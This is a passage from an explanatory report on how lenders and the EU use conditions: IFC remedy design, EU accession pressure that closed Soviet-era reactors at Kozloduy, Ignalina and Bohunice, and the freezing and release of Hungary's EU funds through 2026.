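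A board has to control the lender's money, so it needs the power to reject a proposed remedy, but not to overturn the investigators' finding of a breach. The rules could let that finding stand and require directors who disagree to publish their reasons. They could also set a date for publishing the investigators' report. CAO finished its Cambodian report in October 2025, but the public did not see it until the board had decided, eight months later.

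IFC has little influence over a company once it has sold its shares or the company has repaid its loan. In the Philippines, people affected by coal plants are still seeking a remedy from a bank, but IFC sold its last shares in that bank in 2025. A lender could set money aside for remedies at the start of an investment. Half a per cent of a $50 million investment is $250,000, enough to cancel about 54 average Cambodian microloans. If unspent money went into a common fund for later cases, the lender would gain less by contesting a finding. The drawback is that every borrower would pay slightly more, including those that cause no harm.

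In the Cambodian case, the board that had adopted the policy also interpreted it, in a dispute involving its own institution. A separate panel of lawyers could instead give a binding interpretation within, say, 60 days of a complaint. The board could still change the policy, but only for future investments. The 18 borrowers might then have lost in the spring of 2022, but they would have known whether the policy covered their complaint before telling investigators about their debts. IFC could also have clarified its rules four years earlier.

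## Using EU membership to change environmental and nuclear safety policy

The European Union asks countries that want to join to rewrite almost all of their environmental law, and it can refuse them membership if they don't. Membership brings access to the EU's market, a share of its budget and a vote on its laws. The EU also persuaded Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia to shut eight working nuclear reactors. Western governments had already tried to get those reactors closed by offering money alone, so the closures allow an unusually direct comparison of money and membership as rewards for the same action.

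### How a country joined in 2004 or 2007

Ten countries, eight of them formerly communist, joined the EU in May 2004. Bulgaria and Romania followed in January 2007. For the negotiations, the EU divided its body of law, the acquis, into 31 chapters, including one on the environment and one on energy, which included nuclear safety.

Work on a chapter began with screening, in which officials from the European Commission, the EU's executive, went through the EU's laws with the candidate's officials and listed the gaps. The candidate could negotiate when it would start applying a law, but not what the law required. The existing members closed the chapter provisionally once they were satisfied, and could reopen it if the candidate fell behind. From 1998 the Commission also published a yearly report on each candidate. Every member government had to approve the final treaty, so each had a veto.

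A country's laws show little about the state of its reactors, so the EU added a technical check. In July 2001 the member governments approved a procedure for monitoring whether candidate countries were following the EU's nuclear safety recommendations. They gave the work to a special working party on nuclear safety, as described in the Council of the European Union's *Peer review status report* (2002).

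Candidates could also negotiate transition periods, which let them join before they complied with a particular law. These mattered most where compliance required new infrastructure. EU law requires all but the smallest towns to collect and treat their sewage. Poland had until the end of 2015 to comply fully and Romania until the end of 2018, both more than a decade after joining. A candidate therefore had to pass its wastewater law before joining but could build many of the treatment plants afterwards.

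### Aid and the cost of the environmental rules

Three programmes helped the central and eastern European candidates prepare.

| Programme | What it mainly paid for | Rough budget per year, 2000–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| PHARE | Stronger ministries and inspectorates, and related investment | €1.5 billion |
| ISPA | Large environmental and transport projects, in about equal shares | €1 billion |
| SAPARD | Farms, food processing and rural areas | €0.5 billion |

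These sums were small compared with the investment the ten countries needed to meet EU environmental law, which was estimated at about €80 billion to €120 billion. At €500 million a year, the environmental half of ISPA would have provided €3.5 billion over seven years, or 3.5 per cent of a €100 billion total. Countries that joined the EU gained access to much larger funds, so grants eventually covered more of the cost. Until then, governments had to find most of the money themselves or delay the work.

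Aid could do more about a shortage of skilled staff through twinning, in which officials from a member state share their methods with their counterparts in a candidate country. This may help a ministry that has never issued a discharge permit more than another deadline would. Baker (2015), in *EU Conditionality and Environmental Policy in South-eastern Europe*, notes that Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden were especially active in environmental twinning.

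### Laws, treatment plants and pollution

The most certain effect of EU membership was on national law, because countries had to adopt the acquis, the body of EU law, in order to join. Some of these laws might have come anyway. Lithuanian environmentalists, for example, were already campaigning against the Ignalina nuclear plant in the late 1980s, when Lithuania was still part of the Soviet Union. But without the offer of membership, a dozen governments with different problems are unlikely to have chosen the same detailed rules within a few years of each other.

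It takes longer to see whether practice changed than whether the law did. A new sewage law might lead to a treatment plant ten years later, paid for largely by EU grants that the country received as a member. The accession condition, the grants and the EU's power to take members to court would then all have helped get the plant built.

Pollution is the least reliable measure of accession's effect, because heavy industry in the region collapsed after 1989. If a country's steel output falls by 40 per cent and each tonne causes 25 per cent less pollution, total pollution from steel falls by 55 per cent (0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45). With constant output, it would have fallen by only 25 per cent, and part of that may have come from the oldest mills going bankrupt. Accession rules can hardly explain a fall in the three or four years before 1994, when Hungary and Poland became the first of these countries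 to apply. A fairer test would start in the late 1990s, measure pollution per tonne of output, and include countries such as Ukraine that had a similar collapse but were not candidates at the time.

Most of these difficulties do not arise with reactors, because each one has a known closing date and industrial decline does not shut a nuclear plant that supplies much of a country's electricity.

### Why the EU wanted eight reactors closed

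The eight reactors were of two Soviet designs. Ignalina in Lithuania had two RBMKs, the type that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. An RBMK uses graphite to sustain the nuclear reaction and water to cool the reactor. The water also absorbs some of the neutrons that drive the reaction, so if it boils away, the reaction can speed up just as the cooling fails. Western experts concluded that new equipment could reduce this flaw but not remove it.

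The other six, four at Kozloduy in Bulgaria and two at Bohunice in Slovakia, were VVER-440/230s, an early version of the pressurised water reactor, a design common in the West. The core heats water in a closed circuit of thick pipes. If one of the largest pipes breaks, radioactive steam escapes. Western plants normally have a steel and concrete shell to contain it, but none of the eight reactors did. Experts also worried that years of radiation had made the steel vessels around the VVER cores brittle, and that a sudden rush of cold water might crack them.

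In 1993 the Commission judged that neither design could be upgraded enough. The heads of Western Europe's nuclear regulators reached more varied conclusions in WENRA's *Nuclear safety in EU candidate countries* (2000). They thought Ignalina could not realistically become as safe as Western reactors of the same age. Kozloduy's four old units had improved but were still not acceptable, and work there was at least three years behind Bohunice. The two old Bohunice units could reach the Western level if engineers solved the one remaining problem of how the building would cope with a large pipe breaking.

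The table gives closing dates from the European Court of Auditors' *EU financial assistance for the decommissioning of nuclear plants* (2011).

| Reactor | Closing date under the original design | Actual closing date | Years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy 1 | 2004 | 2002 | 2 |
| Kozloduy 2 | 2005 | 2002 | 3 |
| Kozloduy 3 | 2011 | 2006 | 5 |
| Kozloduy 4 | 2011 | 2006 | 5 |
| Ignalina 1 | 2013 | 2004 | 9 |
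| Ignalina 2 | 2017 | 2009 | 8 |
| Bohunice V1, unit 1 | 2008 | 2006 | 2 |
| Bohunice V1, unit 2 | 2010 | 2008 | 2 |

All three governments closed their reactors by the dates they had agreed with the EU. Lithuania accounted for 17 of the 36 reactor-years of operation lost, and its reactors were by far the largest.

### What money achieved on its own

*The Limits of Conditionality* (Van Oudenaren, 2001) describes the first attempt to close these reactors, which began in 1992 when the G7 countries agreed on a plan for Soviet-built plants. The G7 would pay for quick safety improvements at the most dangerous reactors, and the host governments would promise to close them. A new fund at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) handled the grants.

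Bulgaria was the first to sign, in June 1993. It accepted 24 million ecus (the forerunner of the euro) and promised to shut Kozloduy 1 and 2 by the end of 1997 and Kozloduy 3 and 4 by the end of 1998. The money paid for fire protection, control room equipment and an emergency water supply. By 1995 a new government was distancing itself from the promise, and in March 1998 Bulgaria confirmed that it would not keep it. The EBRD agreed to a postponement the next month.

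The order of payment explains much of this failure. The grant paid for improvements that the plant needed while it was still running, so Bulgaria had the money before it had to close anything. In the earlier inequality, q was close to 1. The improvements also raised the cost of complying, because the state company that ran Kozloduy had paid 57.8 million of the programme's 125.1 million ecus itself and did not want to write off a plant it had just repaired. According to RFE/RL (2000), a Greenpeace campaigner complained that governments used Western-funded upgrades to argue that their reactors were safe.

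The G7 could have refused to pay for repairs, but people would then have lived beside more dangerous reactors until the dispute ended. The EBRD could have kept some leverage by holding back a grant for something other than the plant itself until shutdown.

Slovakia turned down a much larger offer in 1995, when the EBRD was ready to lend 412.5 million German marks to help finish a newer nuclear plant at Mochovce. The conditions included closing the two old Bohunice units by 2000 and raising electricity prices. The Slovak government withdrew its request at the last minute. A Czech-Russian group had offered to finish Mochovce for about a third less, with Russian finance and no demand to close Bohunice. This rival offer made the EBRD's loan a weak incentive to accept its conditions.

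Lithuania's conditions were looser. In 1994 it accepted 33 million ecus and agreed to stop running each reactor at its Ignalina nuclear plant once the tubes that hold the reactor's fuel needed replacing, which could happen between 1998 and 2004. Ignalina supplied 88 per cent of the country's electricity in 1993, and the alternative was more oil and gas from Russia, which had already cut off supplies once. By 1997 the government was considering running the plant for another 10 to 15 years.

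The early grants made Kozloduy safer to operate but did not lead to closure. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found alarming conditions there in 1990 and 1991, but significant improvement on later missions.

### What changed when membership was at stake

In December 1998 EU leaders agreed to use the accession process to press for the closure of the oldest Soviet-designed reactors, according to a British government statement in Hansard (1999). Within a year the governments of Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia had all announced closing dates.

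Bulgaria is the clearest case. In 1999 its prime minister, Ivan Kostov, called the demand for a timetable to close reactors at the Kozloduy nuclear plant a "meaningless diktat". Late that year the Commission recommended opening membership talks with Bulgaria, on condition that it settled the timetable. In November the government agreed to shut reactors 1 and 2 before 2003 and accepted 2006 for reactors 3 and 4, though it later tried to reopen the second date. The EU promised €200 million in grants for dismantling, and Euratom, the EU's nuclear body, provided a loan of €212.5 million to modernise Kozloduy's two newest reactors.

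Kostov's government was in office before and after the change of position, so an election cannot explain it. Persuasion cannot explain it either, because Bulgarian officials kept arguing that the reactors were safe. Membership was still seven years away, which should have weakened the incentive, but the Commission could offer an early part of the reward, the opening of talks, within weeks.

Even then, the threat was not perfectly credible. Van Oudenaren notes that the EU was reluctant to hold Bulgaria back over the nuclear dispute alone, and it settled for closure dates five to eight years later than those Bulgaria had accepted in 1993. The EU might have opened talks even if Kostov had refused.

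Slovakia may have changed its mind for more than one reason. Under Vladimír Mečiar's government, Austria's threats to veto Slovak membership had little effect because Slovakia had little chance of joining soon. Mečiar lost the September 1998 election, and a year later the new government announced that the Bohunice units would close in 2006 and 2008. The new government wanted better relations with the EU, and new forecasts suggested that the country needed less electricity than Mečiar's planners had assumed. The prospect of membership probably mattered, but it improved at the same time as a government that was easier to convince took office.

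Four of the eight reactors shut after their countries had joined the EU. Lithuania and Slovakia joined in May 2004 and shut theirs between the end of that year and 2009. The EU could no longer refuse them membership, but it had written the closure dates into the accession treaty, which it could enforce in court, and it was still paying for the dismantling. Bulgaria closed its last two old reactors on 31 December 2006, the day before it joined.

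### Whether the later closures were still justified

Bulgaria kept improving Kozloduy 3 and 4 after it agreed to close them. In 2002 an IAEA review team concluded that the improvements to the two reactors matched those made at similar plants of the same age. It also found that the reactors could cope with a break in any of the pipes around the core, the main concern WENRA had raised two years earlier.

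The Bulgarian government used the review to try to reopen the question. In September 2002 it accepted 2006 as the closing date on condition that the EU sent its own experts and took their findings into account, according to BTA's *Bulgaria Agrees to Decommission Kozloduy Units 3, 4* (2025). The experts came in November 2003, and their leader, Antonio Madonna, said that the plant had met all the EU's safety recommendations, according to the environmental group Bellona (2003). In *Review of the closure dates for the Kozloduy nuclear power plant units* (2003), Chichester and Van Orden, two British members of the European Parliament, objected that the demand rested on ten-year-old criteria. The EU did not change its position, and in 2005 the British ambassador in Sofia was still saying that the units should close as agreed, according to Bellona (2005).

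Politics played a part. Anti-nuclear feeling was growing in some member governments and in the European Parliament, and Austria had threatened vetoes. But the EU was willing to let the candidates keep nuclear power. It accepted newer Soviet-designed reactors in Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia, and lent money to improve some of them.

A better defence of the EU's position is that the favourable reviews were narrower in scope. A reactor can match others of its type and age and still lack the heavy containment shell of a Western plant. The experts in 2003 were checking whether Bulgaria had followed the EU's recommendations, which may have been less strict for a reactor with three years left to run than for one with twenty.

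The EU also had to consider how other candidates would respond. If Bulgaria had won a reprieve by investing in its old reactors, Slovakia, whose units WENRA had rated more highly, could have asked for the same. Lithuania would have had a reason to spend more on Ignalina and then claim that closing it was wasteful. Bulgaria had already broken one promise in this way.

The case for closure was strong at Ignalina throughout. It was reasonable at Kozloduy 1 and 2, which had only two or three years of their design life left and needed a lot of work. At Kozloduy 3 and 4 and at Bohunice, the technical case had weakened considerably by the time the reactors closed, and the EU was mainly holding governments to an agreement.

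The EU could have avoided some of this dispute by demanding a level of safety instead of the closure of a type of reactor. A demand that Kozloduy reach the Western standard by 2003 or shut down would have rewarded Bulgaria's engineers for their work. But someone would have had to judge whether the plant had reached the standard, under heavy pressure from both sides. A closing date requires no such judgement, but it applies even if the reactors have improved.

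### What the closures cost

The EU set aside about €3.8 billion for the three countries between 1999 and 2020, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016). Lithuania was allocated €1,818 million, Bulgaria €1,143 million and Slovakia €849 million. Most of the money was for dismantling the plants and handling their waste. Until 2013, some also went towards replacing the lost electricity.

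These sums don't measure the cost of early closure alone, because every reactor must eventually be dismantled and closing one two years early brings that bill forward by two years. Slovakia lost only four reactor-years of operation by the original design dates, so much of its €849 million paid for work it would soon have faced anyway. None of the three governments had saved enough for that work, which made the money more attractive to them than compensation for lost electricity alone.

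Estimates of the losses depend mostly on how long the reactors would otherwise have run. BTA reports an estimate of more than €8 billion for Kozloduy's four units and says they closed 30 years early, but they closed only two to five years before the design dates in the auditors' table. Running them longer may have been possible, since operators elsewhere have extended the lives of old reactors, but it would have required more investment and new licences.

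A Bulgarian member of the European Parliament later put the lost output of Kozloduy 3 and 4 at about €400 million a year, based on a price of 100 leva (about €51) per megawatt-hour, according to BTA's *European Parliament Energy Committee Adopts Report on Kozloduy NPP*. The two units had a capacity of 880 megawatts. Running without a break, they would have produced 7.7 million megawatt-hours a year, worth about €394 million. The €400 million is therefore the value of all the electricity they could have sold, before subtracting the costs of fuel, staff and repairs. At that rate, the lost output would be worth €2 billion over the five years left in the units' original design life and would take 20 years to reach €8 billion.

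The closures also increased pollution, because coal plants replaced at least part of the lost output. Kozloduy 3 and 4 had produced some 12 per cent of Bulgaria's electricity. If the reactors would otherwise have run 80 per cent of the time and coal replaced all their output, emissions would have risen by about 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, assuming roughly one tonne per megawatt-hour. The actual increase was probably smaller, because Bulgaria could also export less electricity. The EU was asking the same countries to clean up their air, and it had no common measure for comparing a small chance of a nuclear accident with the certainty of more pollution from coal.

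### Shutting a reactor and taking it apart

Dismantling the reactors went much less smoothly than closing them, although the governments, sites and source of money were the same. By 2011 all eight reactors had shut on schedule, but the auditors found that dismantling was slow and that the three countries were about €2.5 billion short of the money they needed. Five years later, the estimated cost of dismantling had risen to at least €5.7 billion, or about twice that if permanent disposal of the most dangerous waste was included. Lithuania had postponed completion from 2029 to 2038.

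Some of the delay was technical, since nobody had dismantled an RBMK before. But the auditors also concluded in 2016 that the EU's programmes had not created the right incentives to finish on time and at a reasonable cost. The EU could pay up to the whole cost of a project, and by the end of 2010 it had spent or committed €147 million on wages for around 1,500 employees at the three plants. A state company funded this way has little reason to hurry, because its income depends on the work continuing.

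The money for replacing lost electricity was even less closely tied to the closures. The European Court of Auditors found that it had paid for better insulation in Bulgarian schools, hospitals and theatres. In Slovakia it helped modernise an obsolete power grid that would have needed the work anyway. Only the Bulgarian programme had begun with an assessment of what the closures made necessary, and by 2011 that assessment was out of date.

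The auditors recommended ending the special programmes after 2020, or at least setting time limits and making governments pay a proper share. Faster progress was possible. Bulgaria opened a national repository for less dangerous radioactive waste, with about €76 million from the international fund, and now aims to finish decommissioning at Kozloduy by 2030, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 2011 it had expected to need until 2035.

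Compliance with a wastewater law, like the dismantling of a reactor, is harder to check than a reactor shutdown. If a closed reactor started supplying power again, grid operators in neighbouring countries would notice within minutes. Inspectors checking wastewater treatment have to visit hundreds of towns repeatedly to catch idle plants like those in the river example.

The costs of closing a reactor and building sewage works also fall on different people. A cabinet can order a state company to close a reactor and use EU money to help the affected region. Sewage works depend on hundreds of town councils, each of which must raise its share of the money and persuade residents to accept higher water bills. Councils gain from EU membership only as part of the country, and a delay by one council has little effect on what the country receives. An aid programme could address this by paying each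 town when its plant passes an unannounced test.

A reactor can still be restarted for some time after it is shut down. In January 2009, when a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off Slovakia's gas, the Slovak government announced that it would restart the Bohunice unit it had shut days earlier, but gas supplies resumed before it did so. Removing the fuel and cutting up the turbines makes a restart steadily less practical, so funding for the first stages of dismantling should be faster and better targeted than funding for the rest.

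### South-eastern Europe and a distant reward

At a 2003 summit in Thessaloniki, the EU declared that the future of the Balkans lay within the Union. Of the western Balkan countries that received this promise, only Croatia has joined, in 2013. At the 10 per cent discount rate used for the smelter, a reward of 100 that arrives after 23 years is worth 11 at the start, which is too little to justify a high adoption cost.

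Doubt about whether the EU will keep its promise of membership makes the delay worse. Countries in the region first sign an association agreement, which requires them to bring their laws closer to the EU's. Baker argues that the Commission came to see these agreements as a possible alternative to membership, although in central Europe they had led to membership. Environmental conditions have also become more demanding. In the 1990s the EU mainly checked whether a country had passed the required laws, but it later asked for working inspectorates and local authorities that could apply those laws.

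Baker finds gains across south-eastern Europe, which in this study also includes some EU members. Environmental laws became more comprehensive, investment in infrastructure rose, and governments modernised their administration. EU pressure partly made up for a lack of domestic interest in the environment. But national and local authorities remained weak, and urban air pollution, dirty water and poorly managed waste persisted. EU investment also intensified economic activity, which put new pressure on the environment.

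The long wait is one explanation for this weaker record. Others are a decade of wars that central Europe avoided, and the neglected industry and weak public institutions the region started with. Croatia had also been through war but still met the conditions for entry. This suggests that a nearer reward helps, although Croatia was also richer than most of its neighbours.

Accession talks on the environment have started late in the western Balkans. Montenegro opened them in December 2018, Serbia three years later and Albania in September 2025, sixteen years after its association agreement came into force. In 1999 Bulgaria agreed to closing dates for nuclear reactors in return for just the opening of accession talks. For most of the years since the 2003 Thessaloniki summit, the EU has not offered the western Balkan countries even the opening of talks in return for cleaner air or water.

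## Keeping standards in place after the reward has been given

A closed reactor is hard to restart, but a government can undo a court's independence by changing how it appoints judges. The prospect of EU membership no longer gives a government a reason to comply once its country has joined, because the EU has already given its largest reward and its treaties contain no procedure for expelling a member.

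Once a country has joined the EU, smaller penalties, such as the loss of grants, have to replace the prospect of membership as the reason to keep standards. Suppose a member receives EU grants worth 10 a year, and keeping a standard costs its government 4 a year. If breaking the standard brings a 60 per cent chance of losing that year's grants, the government can expect to lose 6, which is more than the 4 it would save, so it keeps the standard. But if control of the courts is worth 15 a year to the ruling party, it will take control of them even if it is certain to lose all its grants.

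### Ordinary EU law and democratic standards

The new members continued to comply with ordinary EU law after joining, which puzzled Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier. Before the Commission takes a government to court, it sends a formal warning called a reasoned opinion. Between 2008 and 2015, most new members received fewer of these warnings than most old members, with Poland the main exception.

Some researchers suspected that the new members had copied EU rules into national law without applying them, a failure the Commission might not notice. Studies of how governments applied EU directives in practice did not find that new members generally did worse than older ones.

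Democratic standards held up less well. Hungary joined the EU in 2004, and after Viktor Orbán returned to power in 2010, his government tightened its control over courts, media and universities. Poland's government began a similar campaign against independent judges in 2015.

The EU's penalties for breaking market rules are more credible than its penalties for taking control of judges or broadcasters. The Commission can take a government to court without asking the other members, and a party rarely loses an election by obeying a rule on product labels. Controlling judges or broadcasters, however, may help a party win. Article 7 of the EU treaty allows the other governments to suspend a member's voting rights, but only after all of them agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values. The European Parliament started this procedure against Hungary in 2018, but it stalled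 for years, according to IntelliNews' *Hungary nears exit from Article 7 procedure after Magyar-Metsola talks*. For much of that time, Hungary and Poland could each rely on the other to veto a decision against it.

The EU's Court of Justice has tried to fill part of the gap by ruling in *Repubblika* that members may not lower their protection of EU values after joining, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains. In April 2026 the court for the first time found a separate breach of the treaty article on those values, in a case about a law restricting LGBTI+ content that Hungary's parliament had passed almost five years earlier. A ruling that takes this long may not deter a government focused on winning the next election.

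### Monitoring Bulgaria and Romania

Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in 2007 with unfinished court reforms and weak records on corruption, so it kept monitoring them through the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism, under which the Commission set benchmarks and reported on progress. For three years the EU could have restricted some benefits of membership, such as the recognition of their court judgments in other member states, but it never did.

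In 2008 the European Commission froze several hundred million euros of aid to Bulgaria, much of it left over from the pre-accession programmes, because of fraud and poor management. Later that year it cancelled about €220 million. The Commission froze the aid over misuse of EU funds rather than missed benchmarks on the courts, but the freeze showed that a country could still lose EU money after joining.

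The same monitoring had different results in Romania and Bulgaria. Marović and Barbullushi (2026), in *Enforcement, Incentives, and the Missing Link*, find that it strengthened Romania's anti-corruption bodies when politicians there wanted reform. Bulgaria formally met many benchmarks but still failed to deal with high-level corruption. Marović and Barbullushi conclude that the reports put real pressure on governments only when something else was at stake, such as the frozen funds or entry to the Schengen area, where countries drop routine border checks.

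Two countries are too few to prove this, and the difference between them also fits the view that reform needs domestic support. The Schengen link also had a drawback. It had no formal legal basis, so other governments could block Bulgaria and Romania's entry even if the two countries met the technical rules for open borders. The Commission formally ended the monitoring in September 2023, 16 years after it began. Both countries became full members of Schengen at the start of 2025, so the EU can no longer offer them that reward either.

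### A rule for suspending budget payments

The Conditionality Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2020, allows a penalty that one government cannot veto to protect an ally. The Commission proposes suspending a member state's EU funds, and a qualified majority of the member governments decides. That normally means 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

The regulation applies only if a breach of the rule of law harms the EU's budget, or seriously risks harming it, in a sufficiently direct way. Rigged contracts for an EU-funded road would qualify, as would prosecutors who refused to investigate them, but a biased state broadcaster probably would not. This limit makes a suspension easier to defend in court, but it also means the regulation doesn't cover the many ways a government can damage democracy without affecting EU money.

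The European Parliament (2026) has complained that the Commission treats the regulation as a last resort and that the EU could have suspended a larger share of Hungary's funds. Governments have used the regulation only against Hungary.

### Hungary from suspension to release

In December 2022 EU governments suspended 55 per cent of the commitments in three Hungarian regional development programmes, worth €6.3 billion. They also barred new EU commitments to Hungary's public interest trusts, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*. Orbán's government had used these trusts to take control of universities and other public institutions. Students and researchers at the universities lost access to EU exchange and research programmes, although they had broken no rules. Six universities sued, but the EU's General Court rejected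 their case in September 2026, as Infostart's *Kekva* (2026) reports.

The EU withheld other money under separate rules. The first two rows of the table overlap because both rules blocked parts of the same regional funds.

| Rule | Main reforms required | Money at stake | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionality Regulation | Fair procurement, action on corruption and conflicts of interest | €6.3 billion | €4.2 billion released, the rest lost |
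| Common rules for regional and other funds | Independent courts, academic freedom, changes to the child protection law and asylum system | Nearly €22 billion | €10.2 billion released in 2023, about €2 billion still blocked |
| Post-pandemic recovery fund | 27 "super-milestones", mostly on courts and corruption, and over 100 other steps | €10.4 billion | Nearly all of a €10 billion request provisionally approved |

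One reform could unlock several payments. Telex's *Commission's 2023 decision to unfreeze billions for Hungary should be 'annulled'* (2026) describes court reform as the most valuable item, because almost all the regional money depended on it, as did the recovery fund.

The Commission accepted Hungary's court reform on 13 December 2023. Hungary published the last of the required laws that day and notified Brussels in the early afternoon, and the Commission confirmed the release of the cohesion funds shortly after 17:30, according to Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023). The next day, EU leaders met to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine. Orbán opposed the talks but left the room so that the others could agree. He blocked a €50 billion aid package for Ukraine that night but accepted it seven weeks later.

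Euronews (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament suspected the Commission of paying for Orbán's cooperation, and Parliament took the Commission to court. According to Adevărul's *Ungaria riscă să returneze 10 miliarde de euro către UE*, the Commission argued that it had to release the money because Hungary had formally met the technical milestones. Officials had also discussed the laws with Hungary for months, so a quick final check was not suspicious in itself.

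In February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, recommended annulling the release. The Court's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026) summarises her reasons. The Commission had let Hungary claim the money before the reforms were in force or in use, had not explained why, and had not properly considered other new laws that might cancel their effect. But she thought Parliament had not adequately supported its claim that the Commission misused its powers. The evidence that the payment was premature is much stronger than the evidence that it was part of a trade. The Court does not appear to have ruled by early December. If it agrees with Ćapeta, the Commission could recover the money by cutting later payments, so Orbán's successor would bear the penalty.

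Meanwhile, some of the suspended money expired. At the end of 2025, Hungary permanently lost more than €1 billion meant for 2023 because it had not made enough reforms in time, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Europäische Union* (2026). It had lost a similar sum a year earlier.

Péter Magyar's party defeated Orbán in April 2026 after campaigning on a promise to unlock the funds. On 29 May, Magyar and the Commission agreed on a plan to release €16.4 billion, about 13 per cent of Hungary's annual budget, according to IntelliNews' *Hungary reaches historic political deal with EC on unlocking €16.4bn* (2026). Hungary would join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. Pala (2026) reports in *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress* that the country would also strengthen its own anti-corruption authority, tighten its procurement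 rules and phase out the trusts.

Hungary's parliament changed more than 100 laws to meet the conditions, according to Таралеж's *Европейската комисия одобри отпускането на близо 10 млрд. евро за Унгария*. EU member governments ended the 2022 funding curbs in October and released the remaining €4.2 billion, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026).

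In November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 conditions for its recovery money. Hungary had only partly completed the remaining one, an interim report on the effectiveness of tax rules, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*. If the Commission still considers the condition unmet after hearing Hungary's response, it will reduce the payment proportionally. It told Magyar Nemzet that it would make all approved recovery payments by 31 December (*Brüsszel részlegesen jóváhagyott 10 milliárd eurót az EU-pénzeinkből*, 2026). About €2 billion of regional funds remains blocked over asylum, child protection and academic freedom. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria* reports that Hungary has promised to settle these issues by the end of the year.

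### What the instalments achieved

Freezing the money achieved little with Orbán's government. It passed some court reforms and created an anti-corruption authority, but Marović and Barbullushi judge that it often tailored such changes to the EU's wording while keeping political control of the main institutions. They also think the pressure came too late, after the ruling party had entrenched itself.

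Magyar did far more in five months than Orbán had in over three years, for a similar reward. Much of the difference is explained by their political positions, as independent prosecutors threatened people close to Orbán, whereas Magyar had won votes by promising to pursue corruption. He would probably have passed some of these laws without any EU money. The EU's 31 August deadline for completing recovery reforms more plausibly explains why he passed them so quickly, and the Commission's conditions explain much of their detail.

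The freeze may also have helped Magyar win by making the financial cost of Orbán's policies visible to voters. That effect would be important, but it is hard to separate from other grievances after 16 years of one government. Poland is a partial parallel. In early 2024, the EU cleared the way for it to receive up to €137 billion, about two months after Donald Tusk's government replaced the one that had clashed with Brussels over judges. In both countries the government changed before the main release of money, so neither case shows that withholding funds makes an unwilling government comply.

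Instalments still have an advantage over membership, because the lender can threaten to withhold money each year. Expiry dates strengthen that threat. Because its funds expired, Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion for each year of delay. Otherwise, Orbán could have waited and hoped to collect the full €6.3 billion later.

The Commission's discretion over each payment weakens the threat. A lender that can release €10 billion on its own judgement can also offer that money in an unrelated negotiation, and the recipient knows it. Magyar denied in May that his deal was linked to the opening of talks with Ukraine, but his government moved to lift Orbán's veto within weeks, so some suspicion was unavoidable. Ćapeta's approach would reduce this problem, because a political favour would be easier to spot if the Commission had to publish its reasons for finding each condition met.

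Her approach would also test the 2026 releases. Hungary formally notified its anti-corruption measures on 9 September, and the Commission proposed ending the suspension two weeks later. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune deblocarea a 4,2 miliarde de euro* reports that the Commission said it had examined how Hungary was carrying out the measures. Officials had been following the reforms since May, but four months is too short to learn whether prosecutors will pursue a minister of the new ruling party. The score of 126 out of 127 also calls for caution, because Hungary replaced its original recovery plan in June on the grounds that it was no longer achievable, according to a Council of the European Union document. The government was therefore partly meeting targets it had just helped to rewrite.

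### How conditions can strengthen the people in power

In candidate countries, the politicians who must carry out the EU's reforms often stand to lose from them. Researchers call it state capture when a ruling party and its business allies run public institutions for their own benefit. Solveig Richter and Natasha Wunsch argue in *Money, Power, Glory* (2020), a study centred on Serbia, that EU conditions can unintentionally make state capture worse.

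EU-backed market reforms and public funds create sales and contracts that leaders can steer to their supporters. The accession process also shifts power to the government, because ministers and officials negotiate with Brussels while parliament hurries through long packages of EU law. Leaders also gain prestige at home when European politicians meet them and praise their progress.

Control over information adds to these advantages. Suppose the EU asks a candidate country to set up an anti-corruption agency. The government passes the law, hires 100 investigators and lets the justice minister choose the director. The agency opens 40 cases, all against opposition mayors. If the ministry reports only the number of staff and cases, the country appears to be making progress, even though the ruling party can now use the agency against its rivals.

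The EU may notice and still say little, because it wants Balkan governments to avoid conflict with their neighbours, control migration and support its policy on Russia. A leader who can do this is hard to replace, which makes any threat to stop accession talks less credible. Critics call such governments "stabilitocracies", because outsiders tolerate their undemocratic habits for the sake of stability.

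This account fits Serbia well, but one case cannot show what would have happened without the EU. Ruling parties also take over courts and media in countries that have no prospect of membership. The account would have stronger support if researchers found that leaders tightened control most in the institutions that handled EU money and negotiations.

Several countries carried out difficult reforms under EU pressure. Croatia reorganised its courts, acted against corruption and prosecuted war crimes before it joined in 2013. Its accession treaty let the EU monitor it after signature and recommend a delay if it fell short. Membership was close and the threat was specific, and Marović and Barbullushi attribute late reforms to the prospect of a delay. After accession, reforms that unlocked EU funds continued, but those on media independence and political appointments slowed or stalled.

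Albania began vetting its judges and prosecutors after constitutional reforms in 2016, before its EU membership talks had started. The vetting removed a significant number of them, and EU and American experts monitored it continuously, which made it harder for Albanian politicians to control the result. Membership was no closer for Albania than for its neighbours, so outside checking may have mattered more than the size of the offer. Conditions evidently do not always entrench incumbents, but they are more likely to do so where the government controls both the reform and the evidence about it.

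### Making rewards gradual and reversible

Since 2020 the EU has grouped its negotiating chapters into six clusters. The "fundamentals" cluster, which covers the courts and human rights, opens first and closes last (Brussels Signal, 2026), so a candidate cannot finish the easy chapters and leave judicial reform until the end. The EU can also slow or reverse the talks if standards slip. But the main penalty is still delay, which means little to a leader who doubts that the country will ever join or is comfortable with the present arrangement.

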